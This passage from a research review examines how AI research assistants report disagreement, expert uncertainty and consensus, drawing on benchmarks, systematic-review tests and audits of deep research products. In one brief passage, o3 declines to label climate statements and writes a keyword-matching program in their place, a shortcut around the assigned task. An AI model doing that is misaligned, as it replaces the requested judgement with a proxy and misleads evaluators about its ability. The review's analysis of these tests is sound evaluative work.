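The models differ in size and training, but also in whether they reasoned before answering, which could explain much of the pattern. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned at a low setting, while Shao and colleagues had switched reasoning off for Haiku 5.5 and Luna. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most to information about sources, and it was the only model whose reasoning they could not switch off. Schuster and colleagues allowed no reasoning, and repetition swayed every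 model they tested.

An extra run by Shao and colleagues fits this explanation. They told the models to give only the answer, and Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens (words or parts of words) to 15. The number of its answers that matched the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The run took place at a different time from the main one, so the instruction may not account for the whole change. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by giving one model the same copies with reasoning switched on and off.

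Even the best models depended on information that a research assistant rarely has. Opus and Sol matched the full-information answer in all 998 puzzles when the prompt gave the exact correlation and the other details of how the reports arose. When Shao and colleagues replaced the correlation with a verbal description and left out the other details, Opus matched that answer in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because the prompt no longer contained everything needed to work out the exact figure. An assistant that finds ten pages about the sleep supplement has even less information, since nobody has labelled the pages by source. Metales and colleagues tested unlabelled copies, but only on older or smaller models, and Shao and colleagues tested newer models only with labels. It is therefore still unknown how well a model like Opus 5.5 recognises unlabelled copies.

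## Tests of whether models report disagreement and expert uncertainty

In the copying experiments, the reports mostly agreed, and the model had to treat their agreement as weak evidence. Sources on real questions often disagree, and sometimes the correct answer is that they disagree or that experts aren't sure. To test whether models give that answer, researchers need a record of how much disagreement or doubt there is.

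### ConflictScore

A common way to check a long answer is to split it into short claims and look for a document that supports each one. Suppose an assistant has five trials of a sleep supplement, three favourable and two that found no effect. The claim "The supplement improves sleep" would pass this check, because one favourable trial is enough. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to split the answer into claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

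The labels give two scores, and lower is better for both:

count score = claims in conflict / all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Suppose two of the five trials also report that side effects were rare, and the others don't mention side effects. The table gives scores for three descriptions of the sleep results, each followed by the claim that side effects are rare.

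| What the answer says about sleep | Claims in conflict | Count score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The supplement improves sleep." | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.20 |
| "The supplement improved sleep in some trials but not in others." | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Three trials found an improvement. Two trials found none." | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | (0.4 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.33 |

The second answer scores 0, the best possible score, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. The third answer is the most informative, but it scores worst if the model splits it into two claims and treats each trial as contradicting the claim about the other trials' results. Liu and colleagues suspect that something like this affected their own results.

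The labelling seems reliable. On 2,293 examples from existing datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 90% of those with a conflict and 98% of those without. The researchers checked 50 of the errors by hand and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated answers in the datasets.

In a further test, three models wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 topics, using documents that gave conflicting answers to a question such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. One prompt only requested a report. A "balanced" prompt instructed the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. A "super-balanced" prompt added detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed.

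| Model | Count score, plain | Balanced | Super-balanced | Ratio score, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 | 0.171 |

About half of the claims were in conflict whichever prompt the models received. The balanced prompt lowered the count score by less than 0.02, and Qwen3-32B did worse with the longer rules than with the plain prompt. With 100 topics, differences this small could be due to chance. It's also unclear from the scores whether the prompts failed to improve the reports or the scoring missed an improvement, since the longer rules call for the kind of attributed sentence that scores badly in the supplement example. Nobody scored human-written reports, so it's unclear how close to 0 a fair report would come.

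The models look better on the ratio scores. Dividing the ratio score by the count score suggests that, for a typical claim in conflict, no more than about 30% of the documents that took a side contradicted it. The models mostly gave the majority view in their documents without mentioning the minority view.

Telling a model where its first answer conflicted with the documents it was given worked better than general instructions to weigh the evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, giving models ten web documents per question and two answers to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose correctly 84.9% of the time. Instructions to weigh the evidence raised this to 86.8%, and feedback about conflicts raised it to 89.0%. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points from the feedback. Because these questions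 have definite answers, the test shows that noticing conflict can help a model find the right answer, but it does not measure whether a model says so when a question has no definite answer.

One model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then gave a worse answer because four documents claimed that chewing it is illegal too. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, whether it is an official source, a carelessly written web page or a copy of one. It also depends on the search finding an opposing document, so an assistant given only one favourable trial could write "experts agree that the supplement improves sleep" and still get the best possible score of 0.

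### The same studies, with reviewers' conclusions as the answer

Systematic reviewers weigh their sources. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 24 models reached the same conclusions as the reviewers when given the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. The models answered 284 questions about how an outcome compared between two treatments, choosing from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The reviewers' conclusion counted as the correct answer. The models did not have to search for the studies; they received the full article where its licence allowed this, and otherwise the abstract.

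DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. No model reached 60% on questions that rested on a single study, so reconciling sources was not the only difficulty. The models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower", and all did poorly when it was "uncertain effect". The better models rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference".

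All 24 models got one such question wrong. It concerned a trial in which school contacts of people with COVID-19 either took daily tests or isolated for ten days. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article, but its answer mentioned neither problem. It answered "no difference", treating the lack of a significant difference in infections as no effect, as vote counting does.

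DeepSeek V3 did better on a study of 87 infants in which two babies in one group, and none in the other, developed a serious bowel disease. It was the only model to answer correctly, pointing out that so few cases left the effect uncertain.

The answer key also loses some of the reviewers' uncertainty. When reviewers wrote "no significant difference", Polzak and colleagues labelled the conclusion "no difference", even though such a result may not rule out a real effect. In one question about drainage after surgery, two studies gave mixed results and DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the studies and found no significant difference, so the answer was marked wrong. Whether it was wrong depends on how precise the pooled estimate was, which the label doesn't record. The key also labels "may reduce" as "lower", so a model gets no credit for keeping the reviewers'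 "may".

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and on 41% of those where none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't question what studies report. But DeepSeek V3 itself had judged what each study pointed to, by answering the question from that study alone. When a question had only one study, the two tasks were nearly the same, so part of the gap was bound to appear.

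Models still had difficulty with weak evidence when prompted to grade the design and strength of each study. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) set a harder version of the task in *MedMeta*, where models write the conclusion themselves. Given the abstracts behind 81 medical meta-analyses, the best model scored 3.17 out of 5, as judged by a panel of three other models. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, scores fell to about 1. The same models had scored between 1.3 and 2.1 when they saw only the title, so they knew something about the real conclusions and still followed the false abstracts. A model asked to summarise documents should mostly follow them, but a careful summary would have mentioned that the abstracts contradicted what was known.

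Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little more recent evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from single papers about microbes and cancer, but it includes identifying contradictions among the skills that still need work. Some researchers instead let a model decline to answer when its documents conflict, as Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) do in *When Evidence Conflicts*.

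### Guessing how confident climate scientists are

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its report writers to attach a confidence level to their findings. The level reflects the evidence and how far experts agree, so the reports are a rare statement-by-statement record of expert opinion. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) used CLIMATEX, a collection of 8,094 such statements. They asked models to guess whether each of 300 test statements, shown without its level, had low, medium, high or very high confidence.

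Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% of the 300 statements right, compared with 36.2% for people without expertise in climate science and 25% for random guessing. Only three people took the test, so the human figure is only a rough comparison. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the other statements scored 53.7%. The margin of error on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so its lead over the older Gemini 1.5 Pro (45.0%) could be due to chance.

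The wording of the statements also reveals part of the answer. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 statements itself and instead wrote a short program that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The program scored 40.7%, higher than the human score.

Almost every model overestimated confidence on average, mainly because it rated low- and medium-confidence statements too high. Some of this is unavoidable, since a wrong guess about a low-confidence statement can only be too high, so the average across all levels is more informative. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), GPT-4o's average guess was 0.28 too high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.07 too high.

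When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its score rose to 89.3%. The IPCC publishes each confidence level in the same sentence as the finding, and Lacombe and colleagues don't rule out that the model found that sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether search improves a model's judgement. For a research assistant, however, looking up the experts' published confidence is better than guessing it, and the user gets a claim about the field with a proper source.

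### What longer reasoning did

Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before answering. They use "calibration" to mean how closely the model's guesses match the experts' levels, whereas the term usually means how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are correct.

Without reasoning, the model was right 41.7% of the time. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Overconfidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21% at 384 tokens. The researchers found a similar pattern with 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer. Reasoning lowered accuracy on these from 66.9% to 62.4% straight away, and overconfidence rose from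 16% to 36%.

They conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration, which is too strong for a test of one model whose accuracy on the climate statements fell and then recovered. It is safer to conclude that more reasoning didn't reliably help. Polzak and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek V3 beat its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1. The models that reasoned did very well on the puzzles about copied reports, but those prompts contained everything needed to calculate the answer, whereas thinking for longer about a climate statement doesn't reveal what the experts thought of the evidence.

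Nobody appears to have published CLIMATEX results for 2026 models. The closest newer study, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), tested whether models can put the uncertainty they are given into words. It gave nine models simulated forecasts, each a list of 100 probabilities, and asked for one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the forecast was. The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty. For certainty, it used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of the numbers.

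The score of 0.37 probably understates GPT-5.4's ability, because the score falls when a model leaves any of the seven phrases unused. A model that put three phrases in perfect order could score at most 0.65. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the spread of the forecast, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57, still well below its result for likelihood. Giving the model the summary statistics did not help. If the same weakness affects research summaries, a model could report a finding correctly and still describe weak and strong evidence in nearly the same words.

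### Missed disagreement and false balance

A model that mentions every dissenting document risks false balance, and ConflictScore would not penalise it for that. Suppose 99 documents support the claim that smoking causes lung cancer and one denies it. The answer "smoking causes lung cancer" gets the worst possible count score, 1, though its ratio score of 0.01 is only a tiny penalty. The answer "Most studies find that smoking causes lung cancer, but some researchers disagree" can score 0 on both, because every document supports part of it.

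Some contrary documents belong in an answer to a settled question. Liu and colleagues describe how the search assistant Perplexity recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning people with severe allergies. Adding that exception would narrow the advice without suggesting that scientists are divided over vaccines.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) directly tested three small open models for false balance by asking them about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with or without signs that the user was sceptical. None of them showed false balance in a single exchange, though Llama 3.1 8B's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus. After five increasingly sceptical messages, however, it stated basic climate facts less firmly,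 although it rebutted myths more firmly.

All of Cheon's topics are settled, so a model that wrote "scientists agree" about everything would score well. The table shows which errors each test would penalise.

| Test | Missed disagreement or doubt | False balance |
|---|---|---|
| ConflictScore (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, if the assistant has the opposing documents | No, and it can reward it |
| Systematic reviews (Polzak and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, when a model answers "uncertain effect" and the reviewers reached a conclusion |
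| CLIMATEX (Lacombe and colleagues) | Yes, when a guess is too high | Yes, when a guess is too low |
| Sceptical users (Cheon) | No | Yes |

The systematic-review test includes a case of misplaced doubt. Three trials had compared two ways of preventing strokes, medication and a device that closes a hole in the heart, and none found a significant benefit from the device in its main analysis. Sixteen of the 24 models correctly answered "no difference". DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because secondary analyses of one trial favoured the device. This counts as an error, as does the overconfident answer about school testing. But both this test and CLIMATEX score only the label a model picks, and a model that picks the right one might still write a one-sided or falsely balanced report.

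Extra hedging makes conclusions slightly less credible to readers, even when it's warranted. In their study of generics, Peters and colleagues found that readers rated hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible than bare generics on a five-point scale. An assistant that hedged everything would make sound findings slightly less convincing, and readers could no longer use its hedges to identify doubtful findings.

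*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a set of tests that covers both contested and settled topics. Models are expected to hedge on at least 67% of the contested questions, as measured by a program that counts hedging words and disclaimers. Someone has to decide which questions are contested, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body. The word count also can't detect a misplaced hedge, so "experts generally agree that the supplement may improve sleep" would count as hedged even though it claims a consensus.

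## Audits of research assistants in public use

In the tests above, researchers supplied the documents or compared answers with a known correct one. People who use a commercial assistant see only what the product finds and writes. Auditors put the same questions to several of these products and examine the answers. They can't control what each product reads, and a company may change its product soon after the audit, but they examine the answers the public gets.

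### How DeepTRACE takes an answer apart

In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues put 303 questions to nine products in August 2025. Four were search assistants, which answer after a quick web search, and five were deep research agents. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of contentious issues. Their wording favoured one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135, including a request for the most relevant models in computational hydrology, came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

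GPT-5 did most of the analysis. It split each answer into statements and marked those that helped answer the question. For debate questions, it also labelled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident the whole answer sounded. Finally, it judged whether the text of each source the product had listed supported each statement, which took about 80,000 judgements. About 15% of the web addresses led to a paywall or a missing page, and the researchers left these out.

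The result is two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it. In the paper's worked example, an answer has five sources and seven statements, six of them relevant. Four of its seven citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7. One of the six relevant statements has no support in any source, so the unsupported share is 1/6.

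Human annotators repeated 100 of the confidence ratings and 100 of the support judgements. Their answers correlated with GPT-5's at 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for support, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the support judgements are fairly noisy. The annotators didn't check the agree-or-disagree labels. GPT-5 was also one of the models under audit.

### One-sided answers

An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer counts as overconfident if it also gets the top confidence rating.

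| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements per answer | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | about 124 | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | about 24 | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | about 7 | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | about 3 | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% | about 5 | 90.2% |
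| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | about 14 | 58.9% |

The fourth column gives the average number of relevant statements per answer, calculated by multiplying the published average number of statements by the share that were relevant. This number helps explain the differences between products, because an answer with fewer relevant statements has fewer chances to mention the other side. If each relevant statement had a random one-in-twenty chance of going against the question's slant, an answer with 3 such statements would lack an opposing one 86% of the time, and an answer with 24 would lack one 29% of the time. An answer with 124 would almost always include one. The high figures for Gemini and Copilot may therefore partly reflect how little of each answer addressed the question.

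The length of the answers can't explain the result for GPT-5 deep research. If more than half of its answers had no opposing statement among well over a hundred relevant ones, those answers must have argued for one side throughout.

Deep research changed the tone of answers more than their balance. Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions, and more than 90% of its answers sounded very confident, so at least 73% were both one-sided and very confident. In its deep research mode, only 5.6% were both, but 63.1% were still one-sided. The confidence rating is a rough measure, because GPT-5's instructions defined the top level as language that is "very clear and confident", so a plainly written answer could score highly just for being clear.

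### Questions that ask for one side

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show how GPT-5 deep research answered "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?" It argued mainly for a ban in the first reply and against one in the second. They call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. But each question asks for reasons on one side, so a list of those reasons is a fair reply.

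The evidence on bottled water was the same both times, so neither reply can be taken as a summary of it. But the two replies don't show whether the agent was deferring to the user's opinion or doing what the user asked. Neutral questions such as "Should we ban bottled water?" would help to show which, because the request couldn't explain a one-sided answer to a neutral question.

A one-sided answer also doesn't necessarily claim consensus. A list of arguments against a ban doesn't state how many experts accept them, and evidence alone can't settle whether to ban something, because that depends partly on values. An answer can also claim consensus and still count as balanced. "Most experts support a ban, although the industry objects" would qualify because it has a statement on each side, even if the assistant had no evidence about experts' views. The range of 54.7% to 94.8% therefore doesn't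 measure how often assistants invented agreement. Readers may still infer agreement from a long report that cites 18 sources and mentions no opposition, but the audit didn't test what readers concluded.

In its reply against a ban, GPT-5 wrote that "experts argue" that universal recycling and broad taxes on single-use plastics are better policy than a ban. The next sentence begins "As one economist writes" and quotes a proposal for an environmental tax on all single-use plastic drinks. The passage names no other expert, and the quotation covers the tax but not the recycling. The reply thus presents one economist's opinion as the view of "experts", much as in the sleep supplement example.

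In the same reply, "a study" found that plastic bottle waste rose by 8.5% at one university after a ban. Further down, "studies show" that removing bottled water, for example on campuses, increased sales of sugary drinks. The second claim could refer to several studies or to the same one, and a reader would have to open the links to find out.

### What the source scores can and can't detect

DeepTRACE might not penalise the sentence about experts. GPT-5 had to rate a source's support for a statement as "full", "partial" or "none", but the final grid has only yes and no. An economist's article partly supports a claim about what experts argue, so the score depends on whether the researchers counted "partial" as yes or no.

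Source necessity, another of the eight measures, is the smallest share of an answer's listed sources that would still leave every supported statement with at least one source. A low score would reveal padding, such as eight news articles about one trial. But the measure also counts a second, independent trial with the same result as unnecessary, even though a claim about the body of evidence requires such a trial. A high score could therefore mean that an answer has little padding or that it rests each claim on a single source.

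Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the table of results, 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity deep research were not supported by any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. For GPT-5 deep research, four of the eight scores are either 87.5% or its complement, 12.5%, which may be a coincidence. The large differences between products are probably real, but the exact percentages need a second audit.

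### Health questions designed to strain chatbots

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 health questions each, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They published the results in *BMJ Open*. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group.

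Two experts rated 250 chatbot answers and found 49.6% problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). They rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic. Forty of those 49 were replies to open-ended questions. The chatbots did much better on closed questions, which often had one correct answer.

The researchers chose questions that would push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. One question, reported in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. It presupposes these benefits, so a chatbot has to reject the premise to answer well. The debate questions in DeepTRACE put similar pressure on the products.

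The 49.6% also combines several kinds of failure. The raters scored accuracy and completeness and looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. An answer could count as problematic for overstating the evidence for a treatment or for giving a debunked idea equal standing with the science. BMJ Group doesn't break the total down, so the audit doesn't show which error was more common.

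The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two of the 250 questions. But some questions had settled answers, such as whether 5G causes cancer, and a caveat would have made those answers worse.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. When asked for references, none produced a fully accurate list. The researchers note that chatbots don't look up current information by default, so the answers may have come mostly from what the models learned in training. The audit is therefore weaker evidence about research assistants, which search before they answer. All five models were also well over a year old by late 2026.

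### Different models, the same papers

An assistant that cites only real papers and reports them correctly can still give a narrow view of a field if it keeps choosing the same ones. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* with 120 papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, a model saw the titles and abstracts of 30 randomly drawn papers and could cite up to ten. The researchers replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts, so the models couldn't rely on these signs of prestige.

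The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model. They would have received 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about thirty times. If a model chose at random, the chance of a given paper going uncited would be at most about 3 in 100,000.

The models also mostly agreed on which papers to prefer. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, and it was only slightly higher for models from the same company than for models from different companies. The more advanced models shared about twice as many citations as expected by chance. If assistants from three companies cite the same papers in answer to a question, this is weaker evidence that those are the key papers than a user might assume, because the assistants tend to favour the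 same papers. Pooling all eleven models' choices removed only 28% of the excess overlap.

That taste favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied work. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* did well, while a paper on 3D object detection did badly. GPT-5 mini kept nearly the same preferences after other models had reworded every title and abstract, so it was responding to the content rather than the wording.

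Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models judge papers alike or have absorbed the field's citation habits from their training text. Another of their results fits the second explanation slightly better. When they added papers written by the models, each model still preferred some of the new papers to others, but the models agreed much less about which (a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers). The models couldn't have learned anyone's opinion of papers that had only just been written. But the new papers also differed from the real ones in other ways, so this result isn't conclusive.

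Eight specialists chose papers from 53 of the same lists, and their combined choices looked random. This suggests that the models weren't just choosing the papers any expert would pick. But one person completed 41 of the 53 lists, so the comparison is mostly with one reader. A specialist given 30 suitable papers and no particular question to answer may also not care much which ten to cite.

These models chose from a short list, whereas the deep research agent described earlier searched the open web and cited web addresses that barely overlapped between runs. Both results can hold, because an assistant could find different documents each time and still prefer the same kind among them. The ten-paper cap also affected the results. In trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism.

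The experiment covers one topic and doesn't show whether the neglected papers disagreed with the popular ones. If all the papers agreed, leaving some out would do little harm to a claim about the evidence, but if applied studies tend to find that a method fails in practice, leaving them out could make a field look more united than it is.

### Fewer claims than a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how narrow 27 systems' answers were on 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. They used 200 differently worded requests for each topic. A model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims with the same meaning. For comparison, the researchers did the same with text from up to 40 pages found through a Google search on each topic.

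They scored the results with a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If ten claims are equally common, the score is 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of what a system writes and the other nine make up 1% each, the score is 1.65, because a reader would nearly always see the same claim.

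The web pages in the search results scored 3,110 on average and the best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so the web pages were about 19% more diverse than its answers. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers' sample captured less of the variety in the web pages than in the models' answers. Newer models generally gave more diverse answers than older ones, except in the Qwen family, but larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Models averaged about 940 when they answered from memory, and giving them search results raised their scores by about 650 points.

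Greater variety isn't always better, because forty web pages can contain errors and irrelevant details that a good answer should omit, and the diversity score counts false claims the same as true ones. Wright and colleagues say that diversity has to be considered alongside factual accuracy and relevance. Two claims can also differ without conflicting, as when one gives the date the Berlin Wall fell and the other gives its length. The gap in diversity therefore shows that models repeat themselves more than the web does, but it doesn't show that they hide disagreement.

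Users risk mistaking repetition for confirmation. If they rephrase a question several times and keep getting the same main claims, they have learned what the model usually writes. That is evidence about the field only if the model's usual answer reflects research in the field.

The answers were also narrow in a way that favoured English-language accounts. The researchers asked in English about people and events from various countries and compared the answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers matched the English articles significantly more closely for five of eight countries, and didn't match the local ones significantly more closely for any. If an assistant calls one version of a country's history the accepted account, it may be the version accepted in English-language sources. None of the 27 systems was a deep research agent, so it's unclear how much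 a longer search would help.

### Consensus and its meter

Some products are designed to give a verdict on a body of research, including Consensus, a commercial tool that searches academic papers and summarises them. McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes several days of tests in September 2025. The tool's Quick mode summarises the abstracts of up to ten papers. Pro mode uses up to 20 papers and Deep mode up to 50, with the full text where it's available. For some questions, a coloured bar called the Consensus Meter shows how many of the papers answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no".

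When the tester asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, most of the bar pointed towards yes, but the text below it said there wasn't enough evidence in humans. The tester saw similarly misleading bars about fentanyl absorbed through the skin and about treating chronic pain with craniosacral therapy, a hands-on treatment. The McGill Office for Science and Society objects that the tool counts a small set of papers regardless of their quality. This is vote counting, which has the problems described earlier.

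The ivermectin bar might also count a study in which the drug slowed tumours in mice as a "yes", although the person asking almost certainly wants to know about people. Weighting the studies better wouldn't fix this unless the tool also excluded those that don't bear on the question. The name is misleading too, because the bar counts papers rather than expert opinions.

The tool's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It gave a favourable answer when asked about the "benefits" of cupping, but when asked about the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it used different papers and gave a more sober answer, with a caveat about insufficient high-quality evidence. Though this is only one example, users who want to know the state of the evidence may do better to ask for it directly.

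Repeating a question could also change how the tool described the evidence. The tester asked three times how safe it is to take acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy. Two answers said that "some studies" had found no increased risk of low birth weight, while the other attributed the same finding to "large studies and systematic reviews". Both could be true, but the second describes much stronger evidence, and a user who asked once would see only one of them.

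In another test, the tester invented a cancer called "rectal meningioma" and asked about treating it with a real chemotherapy drug. The tester had found no mention of the disease in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The tool described the research as "limited" because the disease was "extremely rare", which suggests that a small body of evidence exists.

The tester was generally impressed. He found no invented references, and the tool recognised another made-up disease and a well-known academic hoax. In a comparison of eight assistants on four questions, most of the answers were good, although ChatGPT's answer on homeopathy showed false balance. He ran these trials himself on questions he chose, mostly in the free mode, so they show that the problems occur but not how often. A librarian had found that the Quick and Pro modes contradicted each other about a surgical technique, but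 the contradiction had disappeared when the tester tried the same question.

### Counting claims about experts

These audits measured one-sidedness, confident wording, accuracy, the choice of papers and the variety of claims. Each of these can contribute to a false claim of consensus or make one more believable. None of the audits measured such claims directly by counting how often an assistant writes "experts agree" or "studies show" and checking the sources for each phrase.

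*Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5* compared the two models' answers about fractured vertebrae with the guidelines of the North American Spine Society. One recurring error was to make a definitive claim where the society's expert panel had judged the evidence insufficient. This kind of comparison requires an existing guideline, and it tests whether a model preserves a panel's doubts, not whether it invents agreement from a single article.

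Researchers could adapt DeepTRACE's grids to count claims of consensus directly. They would pick out every statement about what experts, studies or the evidence as a whole show, then look along its row for the sources that support it. They would also need to record each source's type and which sources are copies, because the grids contain neither. The test would have to include questions with a well-documented consensus, so that an assistant gets credit when it correctly writes "experts agree".

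## Trials of wider retrieval and of sampling several answers

To reduce overgeneralisation, an assistant can retrieve more of the literature before it answers, or it can generate several answers and keep the most common one. These remedies are easy to confuse because both can give the user a tally that resembles agreement. But an assistant that reads one trial of the sleep supplement and answers the question 25 times still has evidence from only one trial.

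### Ways to widen a search

The simplest change is to search for the opposite conclusion too. After searching for "supplement improves sleep", an assistant can search for "supplement has no effect on sleep". This can make unanimous results much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a search that was five times as likely to return a source that agrees left the upper limit on disagreement at 64% after ten unanimous results. Now suppose that an opposing query is five times as likely to return a source that disagrees, and all ten results still favour the supplement. If d is the share of the literature that disagrees, each result agrees with probability (1 − d)/(1 + 4d). The upper limit on d is the value that solves

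[(1 − d)/(1 + 4d)]^10 = 0.05

which is about 6.5%. The factor of five is again made up, but the assistant learns more from failing to find dissent when it was looking for it.

Searching for opposing views shows whether dissent exists, but not how common it is. A search for doubts that smoking causes lung cancer will find some, and an assistant that gave them equal space would create false balance.

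A search program can also diversify its results, so that the top of the list doesn't contain ten versions of one story. A common formula, maximal marginal relevance, picks documents one at a time by the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a document already picked

where λ sets how much relevance counts against novelty. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the program has already picked the favourable supplement trial. The university's press release has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95 to the trial, so it scores −0.035. A trial that found no effect has a relevance of only 0.70 but a similarity of 0.40, so it scores 0.15 and comes next. The weakness is that an independent trial with the same result may also resemble the first one closely. The formula would then push down a replication, which is what a claim about the body of evidence needs.

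An assistant can also build on work that researchers have already done, by searching specifically for systematic reviews and guidelines or by following the references in the papers it finds. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that keyword queries missed most of the relevant papers, while a program that read the whole starting paper and followed references from paper to paper found about ten times as large a share of them.

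Systematic reviewers also write down in advance their criteria for including studies. For the review behind *SciLitBench* (2026), a test of literature-review software, the researchers ran a deliberately broad query in three databases and got 42,981 records after removing duplicates. Their protocol set out the criteria for relevance and how to apply them, first to titles and abstracts and then to full texts. Such rules make it harder to drop a trial because its result is inconvenient, and they let readers see what "the literature" means in an answer.

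### How much of a literature agents find

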